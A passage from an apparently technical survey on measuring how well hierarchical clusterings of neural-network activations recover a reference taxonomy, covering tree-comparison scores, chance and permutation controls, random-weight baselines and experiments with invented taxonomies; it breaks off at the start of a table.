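| Normalised Robinson-Foulds distance | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Triplet agreement | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Cophenetic correlation | 0.87 | 0.46 |

The crossed tree is better than the recovered one, equally good or much worse, depending on the score. Anyone who reports a single tree score therefore also chooses which level of the taxonomy counts most, perhaps without meaning to.

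### Hierarchical mutual information

Perotti, Tessone and Caldarelli (2015), in *Hierarchical mutual information for the comparison of hierarchical community structures*, extended mutual information to trees. Their score starts at the two roots and measures how much the first split of one tree reveals about the first split of the other. It then moves down both trees together and does the same for every pair of branches that have items in common. For nodes $v$ and $v'$ with children $u$ and $u'$,

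$$I(T_v;T'_{v'})=I_{\text{split}}(v,v')+\sum_{u,u'}\frac{|u\cap u'|}{|v\cap v'|}\,I(T_u;T'_{u'}),$$

where $I_{\text{split}}$ is the ordinary mutual information between the two sets of children, calculated over the items that $v$ and $v'$ share. The recursion stops at leaves. Dividing by $\sqrt{I(T;T)\,I(T';T')}$ gives a normalised score.

With single nouns as leaves, the reference tree contains 3 bits, one for each level of splits. The recovered tree shares 1 bit with it at the top level and half a bit at each of the other two, where only the plants match. Its normalised score is $2/3$. The crossed tree shares nothing at the first two levels and 1 bit at the last, so it scores $1/3$. Because each level has equal weight, this score depends less on the top split than triplet agreement does.

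Perotti and colleagues tested the score by swapping randomly chosen items in balanced binary trees. The score fell roughly exponentially with the share of items swapped. For trees with ten levels, their fitted curve gives about 0.82 when a tenth of the items are swapped. In finite trees, the score stayed above zero even after complete shuffling, so it needs a correction for chance, as NMI does. They had no proof that only identical trees score 1, but they found no exception in numerical tests.

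### Nodes with many children

Most taxonomies have nodes with more than two children, but agglomerative clustering joins two groups at a time. Even a binary dendrogram that recovers every group in the taxonomy will therefore contain groups that the taxonomy lacks.

A taxonomy of 20 mammals in four orders of five species each, with no further structure, has four groups below the root, while any binary dendrogram of the same mammals has 18. A dendrogram that recovers all four orders therefore has 14 extra groups, and its normalised Robinson-Foulds distance is $14/22=0.64$. This is nearly twice the distance of the recovered tree for the eight nouns, which contains a real mistake.

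Hierarchical mutual information has the same problem. In a six-item example from Perotti and colleagues, two trees end in the same three groups but score 0.685 because one tree joins two of the groups under an extra node. That score is appropriate if the extra node is a claim about the data, but in a binary dendrogram the node may be there only because the algorithm had to join two groups.

The simplest solution is to count only the reference groups that the dendrogram fails to contain:

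$$\mathrm{missing}=\frac{|G\setminus G'|}{|G|}.$$

Extra splits then carry no penalty as long as they are compatible with the taxonomy. A group that mixes part of one order with part of another still does, because the dendrogram can't contain both that group and the intact orders.

A similar correction works for triplets. The taxonomy doesn't define a closest pair among three bats, or among a bat, a rodent and a primate, so the researcher should leave such triplets out. In the example, this removes 540 of the 1,140 triplets. Counting them as disagreements would limit a perfect dendrogram's score to 0.53. Dendrogram purity needs no correction, because splitting a pure cluster produces only pure clusters.

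Another option is to collapse joins of nearly equal height into a single node before comparing the trees. This can make the dendrogram easier to read, but the result depends on the threshold for "nearly equal", which the researcher has to choose before looking at the taxonomy. Nava and Wyart avoid the issue by drawing binary reference trees from WordNet.

### Scores from common ancestors

The depth of the LCA can show how serious a mistake is. Wu-Palmer similarity divides it by the average depth of the two items:

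$$W(a,b)=\frac{2\,d(\mathrm{LCA}(a,b))}{d(a)+d(b)}.$$

If the root has depth 1, dog has a similarity of 0.75 to wolf, 0.50 to cat and 0.25 to oak. Researchers can correlate these values across two trees, or use them to give partial credit when an item is placed near its correct position.

Partial credit can make a poor result look good. *FoodTaxo* (2025), which uses language models to add concepts to food taxonomies, reports one result in which the model usually placed concepts in the right region of the tree but rarely in the exact position. The average Wu-Palmer similarity was 0.82, but the F1 for exact placements was only 0.22. For non-leaf concepts, the figures were 0.80 and 0.05.

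Depth also counts every step in the tree equally, although "animal" and "mammal" differ more in meaning than "spaniel" and "cocker spaniel". *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (2011) uses information content, $-\log p(c)$, to measure how specific two categories' common ancestor is, where $p(c)$ is the probability of meeting an instance of category $c$ in text. For 28 pairs of nouns, this measure had a correlation of 0.79 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.66 for counting steps and 0.90 for ratings from a second group of people. The exact gap between the two measures is uncertain with so few pairs, but it is a good reason to be careful with depths from WordNet, where some branches have many more intermediate categories than others.

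Hierarchical Structure Retention (HSR) applies LCA depth to a whole tree. Cai, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SC-Taxo*, describe it as a symmetric, bounded ratio between the LCA depths of each pair of papers in a generated taxonomy and in the correct one. They give no formula, but the description fits

$$\mathrm{HSR}=\binom N2^{-1}\sum_{a<b}\frac{\min(d_{ab},d'_{ab})}{\max(d_{ab},d'_{ab})},$$

where $d_{ab}$ and $d'_{ab}$ are the two depths. The root needs a depth of at least 1, because otherwise many pairs would give $0/0$.

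On this reading, the recovered tree for the eight nouns scores 0.95 and the crossed tree scores 0.71. A flat tree, in which every noun hangs directly from the root, scores 0.76, because most pairs in a taxonomy have a shallow common ancestor and a flat tree gets those pairs right. Any use of this score therefore needs the flat tree as a baseline.

A more basic problem is that the published HSR values may not measure ancestral relationships at all. Cai and colleagues report 75.3 for their own system and 74.7 for the best earlier one, CHIME, which prompts a language model to build the hierarchy. Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Taxonomy Generation for Scientific Papers via LLM-Guided Multi-Aspect Clustering*, had reported the same 74.7 for CHIME, but their HSR stands for Heading Soft Recall, which measures how many of the correct headings have a similar heading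 in the generated taxonomy. All six baseline values in the *SC-Taxo* comparison match the earlier paper's Heading Soft Recall values. Unless Cai and colleagues also used Heading Soft Recall for their own system, they are comparing two different quantities. Elsewhere they describe HSR as reflecting the accuracy of headings, which makes it hard to tell which measure they used. Either way, the 75.3 is not good evidence that their system preserves ancestral relationships.

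### Edit distance between trees

Tree edit distance is the smallest number of node deletions, insertions and relabelings that turn one tree into another. Swapping the labels of wolf and cat turns the reference tree for the eight nouns into the recovered tree. This takes two relabelings, so the distance is 2.

Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Catalogue Generation for Literature Review*, adapted this distance to the headings of survey articles. Deleting or inserting a heading costs 1. Changing heading $x$ into heading $y$ costs less if they are similar:

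$$\mathrm{cost}(x,y)=\min\big(1,\;1.2\,(1-\mathrm{sim}(x,y))\big).$$

The similarity is a BERTScore, which compares the vectors of the words in the two headings, here from a language model trained on scientific text. If $\mathrm{CED}$ is the lowest total cost and $|C|$ the number of headings in a catalogue, Catalogue Edit Distance Similarity is

$$\mathrm{CEDS}(C_a,C_b)=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{CED}(C_a,C_b)}{\max(|C_a|,|C_b|)}\right).$$

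A generated catalogue with exactly the right shape would score at least 40 if each heading had a similarity of 0.5 to the correct one. Systems tested on scientific papers mostly score between 19 and 29, which suggests that their trees also differ a good deal in shape from the correct ones.

To validate the score, Zhu, Feng and colleagues had three evaluators rate 450 catalogues, 50 from each of nine methods, for similarity to the human version. CEDS correlated with the ratings at 0.634 (p = 0.027). With 450 data points, the p-value would be far smaller. The reported one fits about a dozen points, so they probably correlated averages over many catalogues. The result supports using CEDS to rank methods, but is weaker evidence that it can rank two individual trees.

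CEDS does not depend on which items are placed under a heading, so a system can score well by writing plausible headings even if it assigns papers to them badly. In experiments by Zhu, Liao and colleagues, CHIME sorted papers into categories hardly better than chance, with an ARI of 0.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Its CEDS was 23.3, close to the best score of 23.8.

The same paper shows that flat scores and a tree score can move in opposite directions. Its system splits each node into a fixed number of children. When the researchers raised this number from 3 to 6, purity rose from 60.2 to 73.6 and NMI from 55.1 to 61.2, while CEDS fell from 24.6 to 19.9. The trees went from having 1.1 times as many nodes as the human ones to having 1.9 times as many. ARI also fell, from 21.7 to 18.2, so part of the rise in purity and NMI probably came from their usual bias towards more clusters.

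CEDS is a poor choice for dendrograms of activations. Internal nodes have no headings until somebody names them, so the score depends on the names chosen. CEDS also treats the order of siblings as meaningful, but swapping the left and right branches of a dendrogram doesn't change the hierarchy.

### The Task Hierarchical Alignment Score

Gonzalez-Gutierrez, Primadhanty and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Text Representations by Measuring Task Alignment*, wanted to know why some representations of text let a classifier learn from few examples. They suspected that what matters is how few clusters are enough to separate the classes, and designed the Task Hierarchical Alignment Score (THAS) to measure this:

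1. Cluster the $n$ texts hierarchically, without labels.
2. Cut the dendrogram into $k$ clusters, for every $k$ from 1 to $n$.
3. At each cut, give every text a score equal to the share of its cluster that belongs to the target class, for example toxic comments.
4. Rank the texts by this score and calculate the area under the precision-recall curve. This area, $a(\mathcal P_k)$, is 1 if all texts of the target class come before all others.
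5. Average over all cuts:

$$\mathrm{THAS}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}a(\mathcal P_k).$$

The area equals the class frequency when there is one cluster and is always 1 when there are $n$. A good representation reaches a high area while $k$ is still small.

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and colleagues compared five representations, from simple word counts to BERT, on four collections of reviews, tweets and comments. For each pairing of representation and collection, they trained a linear classifier on 100 to 1,000 labelled texts and measured the area under its learning curve. Across the 20 pairings, THAS had a correlation of 0.98 with this area, compared with 0.11 for the Davies-Bouldin index, which measures how compact and separate clusters are without using labels.

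Some of the 0.98 must come from differences between the collections, because classes that are rare or hard to recognise lower both THAS and the classifier's performance, whatever the representation. But within each collection, the five representations also rank in nearly the same order on both measures, with only a couple of adjacent ones swapping places. The result therefore seems sound for these binary tasks. It also fits Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's finding that, for languages, the most compact clusters matched the labels worst.

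THAS can score a taxonomy without anyone having to choose a cut, but it gives every cut the same weight, including the many cuts into tiny clusters that are pure almost automatically. For the label "animal", a tree of the eight nouns with the correct top split scores 0.94. The crossed tree, which mixes animals with plants at the top, still scores 0.85 because every cut into four or more clusters separates them perfectly. Subtracting the score of random clusterings would help. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and colleagues considered this correction but left it out because, they argue, it would be the same for every representation of a given collection. That argument doesn't apply to comparisons between levels of a taxonomy, because categories of different sizes would need different corrections.

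THAS also takes one class at a time and does not test how classes relate to one another. The researchers suggest using it to find which level of a labelling best fits a representation. That would be sensible in taxonomy recovery, alongside a score for nesting.

### Scoring a tree without a reference

*Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two scores for cases where there is no accepted taxonomy to compare with.

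Concept Similarity Correlation (CSC) tests whether concepts that are close in meaning are also close in the tree. An embedding model turns a description of each concept into a vector. CSC is then Kendall's rank correlation, over all pairs of concepts, between the cosine similarity of the vectors, $S_{ab}$, and Wu-Palmer similarity in the tree:

$$\mathrm{CSC}=\tau(S_{ab},W_{ab}).$$

The other score, NLI Verification (NLIV), checks each link between parent and child with a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another. For the link between appetizer and antipasto, the model receives a description of antipasto and the sentence "antipasto is a type of appetizer", along with three rephrasings. The strict version uses the probability that the sentence follows from the description, and the lenient one uses the probability that the two don't contradict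 each other. For a concept $c$ that is $k$ links below the root, with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_k$ along the path, the scores are

$$q(c)=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{k}p_i\Big)^{1/k},\qquad \mathrm{NLIV}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{c\in V}q(c),$$

where $V$ is the set of concepts. A false link near the root lowers the values of all the concepts below it, so it costs more than a misplaced leaf.

In a small example with 16 concepts, moving one inner concept and its descendants lowered CSC from 0.45 to 0.33 and strict NLIV from 0.56 to 0.51. An older measure, which only detects intruders among sibling leaves, did not change. The original taxonomy also had the best combined score in a sample of 10,000 arrangements. There are about $7\times10^{16}$ possible arrangements, so the original almost certainly did not enter the sample by chance. The test therefore shows that the original scored better than random trees,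 which is much easier than scoring better than trees with a few plausible mistakes.

Wullschleger and colleagues then damaged five real taxonomies of food, verbs and medical terms by moving between 2% and 32% of their concepts. Both scores closely tracked F1 against the original taxonomies. On three collections of labelled texts, they also tracked the performance of a classifier that used the damaged hierarchy. When they moved concepts only to nearby positions, which is closer to the errors real systems make, NLIV still tracked F1 well, but CSC did so less well. CSC mainly reflects the overall shape of a tree, so small local errors barely affect it.

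NLIV alone can favour flat taxonomies, because a statement such as "antipasto is a type of food" is true even though it skips a level. Multiplying NLIV by CSC counteracts this. Neither score can be used to compare taxonomies of different concepts, because the underlying models work better in some domains than in others. *FoodTaxo* applies both scores to generated taxonomies and, as a further precaution, judges them with an inference model unrelated to the one used to build them.

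CSC on a dendrogram of activations will be high by construction if $S_{ab}$ comes from the same activations that produced the tree, because it is then a rank version of the traditional cophenetic correlation. Taking $S_{ab}$ from an independent embedding model avoids this, but that model was trained on similar text and may share the same biases.

The formula is more useful when $W_{ab}$ comes from the reference taxonomy and $S_{ab}$ from the item vectors. It then tests how well the taxonomy fits the activations without a dendrogram, so the choice of linkage doesn't matter. Even perfect agreement would not give a value of 1, because a taxonomy has many tied pairs. With the usual correction for ties, the maximum for the eight nouns is 0.77.

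### Choosing a score

| Score | Sensitive to | Insensitive to | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dendrogram purity | Members of a category scattered over the tree | Arrangement above the labelled categories | At every level, as a check that the categories exist as nodes |
| Robinson-Foulds distance | Any group that is not exactly right | Size of the mistake | Small binary taxonomies, especially invented ones |
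| Share of missing reference groups | Categories the tree fails to contain | Extra splits that fit the taxonomy | Taxonomies whose nodes have many children |
| Triplet agreement | Order in which items join | Mistakes low in the tree, unless reported by node | Main score for nesting, with a figure for each node |
| Cophenetic correlation | Heights of joins | Mistakes below a dominant top split | References with meaningful heights, such as dates of divergence |
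| Ratio of LCA depths | Pairs that join at the wrong depth | Lack of structure, since flat trees score well | Only beside the score of a flat tree |
| CEDS | Headings and their arrangement | Which items belong to each heading | Comparing named taxonomies |
| Hierarchical mutual information | Splits that differ at the same depth | Splits that match at different depths | Trees with the same number of levels |
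| THAS | Number of clusters needed to isolate a class | Relationships between classes | Comparing layers or models on one category |
| CSC | Overall fit between similarity and tree | Small local errors | No reference available, or a test of a reference without clustering |
| NLIV | False links between parent and child | Missing levels | Named taxonomies without a reference |

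## Checking a score against chance and simpler explanations

The recovered tree for the eight nouns agrees with the taxonomy on 93% of triplets. To interpret this figure, a researcher needs to know what the same procedure would score if the activations were unrelated to the taxonomy. It also helps to know what something simpler than meaning would score, such as spelling. A careful study would run its controls in roughly this order:

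| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| 1. Shuffle the labels across all items | Luck |
| 2. Shuffle the labels only within the top categories | A score that comes entirely from the top split |
| 3. Use the same architecture with random weights | The input and the architecture, without learning |
| 4. Use input embeddings or plain word vectors | Word co-occurrence, without the later layers |
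| 5. Cluster by spelling or shared tokens | Names that look alike |
| 6. Cluster by word frequency | Common words separating from rare ones |
| 7. Repeat with new seeds, templates and layers | One lucky configuration |

### Shuffling labels and counting trees

The first control keeps the dendrogram and reassigns the names to its leaves at random. If the real labels score $s$ and $M$ shuffles score $s_1,\dots,s_M$, the p-value is

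$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s\}}{1+M}.$$

The added 1 counts the real labelling, so the p-value cannot be zero. The test takes little compute because the clustering did not use the labels and so does not have to be rerun. It is useful even for ARI and AMI, which subtract the average chance score but do not account for how widely chance scores vary.

With eight items, we can work out the chances exactly. A binary tree with $k-1$ items has $2k-3$ places to attach the next one, so there are $1\cdot3\cdot5\cdot7\cdot9\cdot11\cdot13=135{,}135$ possible trees. For balanced trees, there are $8!=40{,}320$ ways to place the items on the leaves. Swapping the two branches at any of the seven joins leaves the tree unchanged, so there are $40{,}320/2^7=315$ different balanced trees.

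How often luck produces the correct tree depends on how the algorithm behaves when there is nothing to find:

| Correct by luck | All binary trees equally likely | Random pairs joined at each step | Balance forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top split | 1 in 601 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 35 |
| All four pairs | 1 in 9,009 | 1 in 1,946 | 1 in 105 |
| Whole tree | 1 in 135,135 | 1 in 19,845 | 1 in 315 |

A study whose clustering method forces a balanced dendrogram should use the last column, because quoting 1 in 135,135 would overstate the evidence by a factor of 429. Sobotka and colleagues use such a method and assign the invented names to positions in the taxonomy at random, so the odds of 1 in 315 hold exactly for a model that has learned nothing about the taxonomy. With other algorithms, shuffling is safer than any column of the table because it keeps the dendrogram's shape.

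Shuffling also preserves the sizes of clusters. In *Self-Informed Neural Network Structure Learning*, Warde-Farley, Rabinovich and Anguelov (2014) grouped 17,000 image classes by how often a network confused them. They gave each of six groups its own extra layers, which raised mean average precision from 36.80% to 39.41%. When they assigned classes at random to groups of the same sizes, mean average precision was 32.97%, so the extra layers alone can't explain the gain. The experiment measures how useful the groups are for classification, not whether they match a taxonomy.

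### Shuffling within the top categories

For the tree that pairs dog with cat, 5 of the 315 possible relabellings give a triplet agreement of at least 0.93, so the p-value is 0.016. All of this evidence for the taxonomy comes from the top split, between animals and plants. If the researcher shuffles names only within each of those two groups, five of the nine possible arrangements score at least as high, and the p-value rises to 0.56.

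Even a perfect tree would only reach a p-value of 1/9, or 0.11, on this test, so one tree of eight items can't provide significant evidence about the lower levels. A balanced taxonomy of 16 items has $315^2=99{,}225$ arrangements within the two top categories. Testing only its lowest level requires shuffling within groups of four, which leaves 81 arrangements and a smallest possible p-value of 0.012.

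Testing a lower level separately is especially important when the training labels already contain the upper level. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (Carbonnelle, 2022) studied image networks trained only with labels for broad classes such as "flowers". The networks that generalised well also separated unlabelled subclasses such as orchids and roses.

### The Mantel test

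Some studies skip the dendrogram and correlate the distances between item vectors with distances in the taxonomy. Eight items have 28 pairwise distances, but these are not independent, because each item contributes to seven of them. If many of the sentences for "wolf" are about a football club, all seven of its distances change together.

The mistake matters more in larger studies. A hundred items have 4,950 pairwise distances, and with that many independent observations a correlation of 0.05 would have a p-value of about 0.0004. But the distances aren't independent, because they all come from the same hundred items, so the evidence for a correlation may be negligible.

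The Mantel test avoids this problem by shuffling items instead of distances. Let $D_{ab}$ be the distance between the vectors of items $a$ and $b$, and $T_{ab}$ their distance in the taxonomy. For each shuffle $\pi$ of the items, the test computes

$$r(\pi)=\operatorname{corr}_{a<b}\big(D_{ab},\,T_{\pi(a)\pi(b)}\big)$$

and compares the unshuffled correlation with these values, using the same formula for the p-value as above. Both tables of distances remain intact, including the dependence within them, and only the correspondence between them changes. Kendall's rank correlation works as well, so the test can provide a p-value for CSC when the similarities come from the item vectors.

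The main objection to the test, familiar from ecology and evolutionary biology, is that it can mislead when items come in clumps. Suppose 100 animals belong to four orders of 25, and the activations put each order in a tight group but arrange the four groups at random. Shuffling individual animals breaks up the groups, so the real correlation will be higher than nearly every shuffled one. The p-value will be tiny, although the activations contain no information about how the orders are related. Only the four orders count as units for that question, and they can form two pairs in only three ways. A claim about the upper levels therefore requires shuffling whole categories, and having enough of them for the shuffle to be informative.

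Other critics point out that reducing vectors to distances discards information, so the test can miss relationships that a direct analysis would find. The partial Mantel test, an extension, is meant to remove the influence of a third table of distances, such as differences in spelling. But its p-values can be too small when the same items clump together in the tables, which is common with taxonomies.

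### Networks with random weights

A tree can match a taxonomy far better than chance even if training contributed nothing to the match. Plate warned Elman that averaging over similar contexts might create the clusters, and this warning applies to modern language models too. Researchers can measure how much averaging contributes by running the same analysis on a network with random weights.

Such a network can do surprisingly well on other measures. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They sampled 100 features from each SAE. For each feature, a language model wrote a description based on example texts, then used the description to judge which marked tokens activate the feature.

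The researchers compared the trained models with three randomised versions: the weights from before training, new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and new random weights everywhere except in the embeddings (the vectors for individual tokens). In the largest model, the interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. When they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, the scores fell almost to chance.

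The gap was wider in small models. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier comparisons, with one-layer transformers and chess models, in which trained networks did clearly better. In their own study, features in later layers of trained models respond to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models mostly still respond to only one or a few. This difference did not show up in the interpretability scores. A feature that responds only to "dog" is easy to describe, which probably explains much of the random models' success. The paper was first called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the newer title is more defensible.

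A random network can have features for "dog" and "wolf" that are each easy to describe, but matching a taxonomy should be much harder because it also requires the two words to be close together. If the embeddings are random too, only shared tokens and similar contexts can bring the words together. If the researcher keeps the trained embeddings, the words may already be close at the input, and random layers will preserve some of that similarity. Randomizing the whole network tests whether training matters at all, while keeping the trained embeddings tests whether training the later layers matters.

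Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, extended the concern to trained models by randomising parts of the SAE instead. On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs whose feature directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points had an average interpretability score of 0.88, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. But a direction that meets this condition can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned one. Two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions rarely reach even 0.1, so these SAEs could still learn a lot. When the directions were fixed, one type of SAE explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% after ordinary training.

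The fully fixed version is therefore the more informative control. It did worse than ordinary SAEs, but by less than one might expect. A study that clusters items by their SAE features could use it to test whether the learned features improve the match with the taxonomy.

Small differences between such scores are hard to interpret. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examines how interpretability scores change with the text corpus, the sample of activating examples, the model that writes the explanations and the wording of those explanations. According to its subtitle, such choices dominate the variance in the scores. Korznikov and colleagues' interpretability scores come from a single run, so the gap between 0.88 and 0.90 could easily be noise.

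*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes turning the comparison with random networks into a formal hypothesis test. Applied to classifiers trained on activations, the test eliminated some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller. The paper also suggests less drastic controls, including randomising one block of layers, using a partly trained model and rotating the activations. Rotation doesn't work as a control for taxonomy recovery because it leaves every distance unchanged and so produces the same dendrogram.

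Some clustering studies have included comparable controls. In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) score clusters with AMI and use untrained image networks as a baseline. Sobotka and colleagues cluster their entities before and after training on the invented taxonomy. Their starting models had already learned ordinary English, so this control also covers any groupings that earlier training would suggest for the invented names.

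### Embeddings, spelling and frequency

Input embeddings show what the model has learned about each token before any context comes in. If they produce as good a tree as layer 20, the layers in between have not improved the match. Word vectors such as GloVe, which come from word co-occurrence without a language model, provide a further comparison. If they match the model's score, co-occurrence is enough to explain the tree, though the model may still have learned the taxonomy.

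The researcher can measure spelling distance by the letters or tokens that two names share, and frequency distance by the difference between the logarithms of their counts. Clustering each set of distances with the same linkage and scoring the resulting trees gives baselines in the same units as the main result. Sorting prompts by script is a baseline of this kind, and it beat two of the three clustering methods in the benchmark with 20 languages.

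Comparing the overall scores can hide what the activations add. Suppose a spelling tree gets 600 of 1,000 triplets right and the activation tree gets 800 right. The 400 triplets that the spelling tree gets wrong are the informative ones. If the activation tree gets 220 of these right, or 55%, it is well above the third that random guessing would get, and spelling can't be the explanation. As with distances, the triplets are not independent, so a p-value would require shuffling the items.

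Clusters from an image network may match a taxonomy simply because related classes look alike, and some reference taxonomies make this explanation impossible to rule out. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) uses BREEDS, a revision of WordNet's hierarchy that puts classes under a common ancestor only if they share visual information. BREEDS removes abstract groupings such as WordNet's "covering", which includes both "umbrella" and "roof". This makes sense for studying vision, but a match with BREEDS can't show that a network groups objects by anything other than appearance.

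### Repeating the study and correcting for the search

A result that depends on one prompt or one random seed is weak evidence. The most convincing repetition uses new items. If three independently invented vocabularies each produced a perfect tree of eight entities, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in 31 million, even if every tree were forced to be balanced. Sobotka and colleagues average most of their measurements over three vocabularies, but each of their published dendrograms shows only one. Agreement between neighbouring layers is weaker evidence than agreement between vocabularies, because each layer of a transformer adds to the output of the previous one.

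If a researcher tries 30 layers and each produces an independent random balanced tree of the eight nouns, there is a 58% chance that at least one tree has the correct top split and a 9% chance that at least one is entirely correct. Real layers resemble one another, so the true chances are lower. Trying four linkages and several cuts at every layer would raise them.

In 2009 neuroscientists demonstrated the problem by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people. When they didn't correct for the number of places they had tested, parts of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a BERT model that has random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. It tests the main directions of variation in each layer and finds that activations along some of them correlate with whether a review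 is positive, at the usual threshold of $p<0.05$. These weak correlations would probably not survive a correction for multiple tests.

Label shuffling can provide this correction if it includes the whole search:

1. Score every combination of layer, linkage and cut with the real labels, and keep the best score.
2. Shuffle the labels once, use the same shuffled labels for every combination, and again keep the best score.
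3. Repeat the second step many times, and compare the real best score with the shuffled ones.

Using the same shuffle everywhere preserves the similarity between layers, so the correction is no harsher than it needs to be.

Takahashi and colleagues made a similar correction in a study that matched 1,854 objects in image networks with the same objects in human similarity judgements, using only the distances among them. They ran the matching procedure 500 times and reported, among other results, the run with the most correct matches. To find the chance level, they simulated 500 random matchings, kept the best, and repeated this 1,000 times. A random matching gets about one object right on average, and the best of 500 typically gets about five. The networks trained on both images and text matched up to about 20% of the objects, so choosing the best of 500 runs can't explain their success.

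The same simulation is less convincing for category-level matches. A real alignment tends to move neighbouring objects together, so it can get a whole category right or wrong. Random matchings scatter the objects independently, which makes very high scores rarer. The simulated chance level for categories is therefore probably too low.

A simpler solution is to score the tree on held-out items, which works for choosing the layer and linkage as well as the cut. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* chose Ward linkage and unit-length vectors after comparing the performance of different options. Choosing settings this way has little effect on comparisons between networks, since they all use the same settings, but it can make the absolute scores slightly too high. With an invented taxonomy, the researcher can choose the settings on one vocabulary and test them on a new one, without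 giving up any items.

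## Results with artificial taxonomies, and why trees form

With an invented taxonomy, the researcher controls everything a model reads about the items. When Sobotka and colleagues trained language models on one, clustering recovered the taxonomy after training but not before. Two mathematical theories help explain why a tree would form.

### Eight entities and their properties

The eight invented entities form four pairs, the pairs form two groups of four entities, and the root contains all eight. Each of these seven categories has two properties of its own, and an entity has the properties of every category it belongs to, six in all. Entities in the same pair share all six. Entities in the same group of four but different pairs share four, and entities in different groups share only the root's two.

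Each training sentence uses one of 30 templates to state one property of one entity, as in "bisder gruffles deakly". No sentence mentions a category, so the taxonomy exists only in the pattern of shared properties.

Sobotka and colleagues took partly trained models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo 2, and continued their training on the original text for 10,000 steps. During the first 5,000 steps, 4 of the 32 sequences in every batch stated facts about the invented entities. These made up about 2–4% of the tokens. The facts appeared far more often than a rare fact does in real text, but when they were sparser, the models had failed to memorise even the sentences they were trained on.

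To test whether the models use the taxonomy, the researchers gave one entity a "probe" property and never stated it for its partner, the target. The six entities outside this pair each received a control property of their own. If the model generalises along the taxonomy, it should find the probe property $P$ more probable for the target $E$ than the control properties $C_1,\dots,C_6$. The induction advantage measures this difference, averaged over a set $F$ of 12 sentence templates, ten of which did not occur in training:

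$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\Big(\log p(P\mid f(E))-\frac16\sum_{i=1}^{6}\log p(C_i\mid f(E))\Big).$$

In both Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, the probe property became more probable for the target than the control properties did, but it was still less probable for the target than for the entity that had it. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, the difference between probe and controls disappeared. The transfer therefore depends on the shared properties, not on some peculiarity of the probe.

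### The recovered trees

Sobotka and colleagues built the dendrograms by applying Matching Affinity Clustering to the names' last-token activations at layer 8. In this setting, the method always returns a balanced tree. After training, the tree for OLMo 2 1B matched the taxonomy perfectly, and the tree for Pythia 160M matched it almost perfectly. Neither model's tree matched before training.

This comparison is good evidence that the grouping doesn't come from the algorithm. Before training, the same algorithm built the wrong tree from the same names at the same layer. A perfect match by luck is also unlikely (1 in 315), although the algorithm did force the tree to be balanced.

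A second measurement avoids this problem because it involves no clustering. Averaged over three vocabularies, cosine similarity between entities rose with the depth of their shared category. Each published dendrogram, by contrast, shows only one vocabulary. The averages could still hide exceptions, because only 4 of the 28 pairs of entities are partners, and a few of those could be less similar than expected without changing the order of the averages. Running average linkage on the same vectors would be an easy check. It will return the balanced tree without being forced to if all partners are more similar than all other pairs, and entities in the same group of four are more similar than entities in different groups.

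The lowest level of this taxonomy is also easier to recover than that of a natural one. Partners share all six category properties, so little in the training text distinguishes them. Dogs and wolves also share many properties, but texts describe many differences between them.

### Larger models, forgetting and context

Models that had seen more ordinary text before the invented facts showed a larger induction advantage. The advantage shrank with model size, both across Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and from OLMo 2 1B to 7B. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can memorise each fact separately and so has less need to represent the categories. In line with this, the larger Pythia models memorised faster and had a smaller advantage during the first 1,000 steps.

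This explanation is plausible, but the only evidence for it is two trends that both follow model size. The models also differed in learning rate, because each kept the rate from its original training run. All models received the same amount of invented text, whereas developers normally give larger models more data.

The dendrograms cover only the 160M and 1B models, so we can't tell from them whether the tree also becomes less clear as models grow. If it does, that would be a simple explanation for the weaker transfer. If a 7B model has an equally clear tree but transfers less, we can infer less about behaviour from recovering the tree than results from the smaller models suggest. Clustering the larger models' activations would settle this with little extra work.

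Once the training data no longer included the invented sentences, both memory for the facts and transfer between partners decayed within a few hundred steps. Training on a second taxonomy that regrouped the same names gradually erased transfer along the first, and transfer along the second was weaker than in a model that had never learned the first.

In another experiment, Sobotka and colleagues trained Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B on one grouping, then gave them prompts whose sentences implied a different one. With more examples in the prompt, the models came to extend a property according to the prompt's grouping instead of the learned one. A dendrogram built from short, neutral sentences would therefore be a poor guide to how these models generalise after such a prompt.

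The main result is more convincing because it also held with Pythia's original batch size, which reduced the invented text to roughly 0.1% of the tokens. The probe property still became more probable for the target than for the controls, although the difference developed more slowly.

### From a table of properties to a tree

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains how a network can acquire a hierarchy by learning which items have which properties. The network is linear and has two layers of weights. Each input $x$ switches on a single unit that represents one item. The first layer turns this input into a hidden vector, $h=W^1x$, and the second predicts the item's properties, $\hat y=W^2h$.

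One of their examples has four items and seven properties (the label "grows", for the property that all four share, is only illustrative):

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
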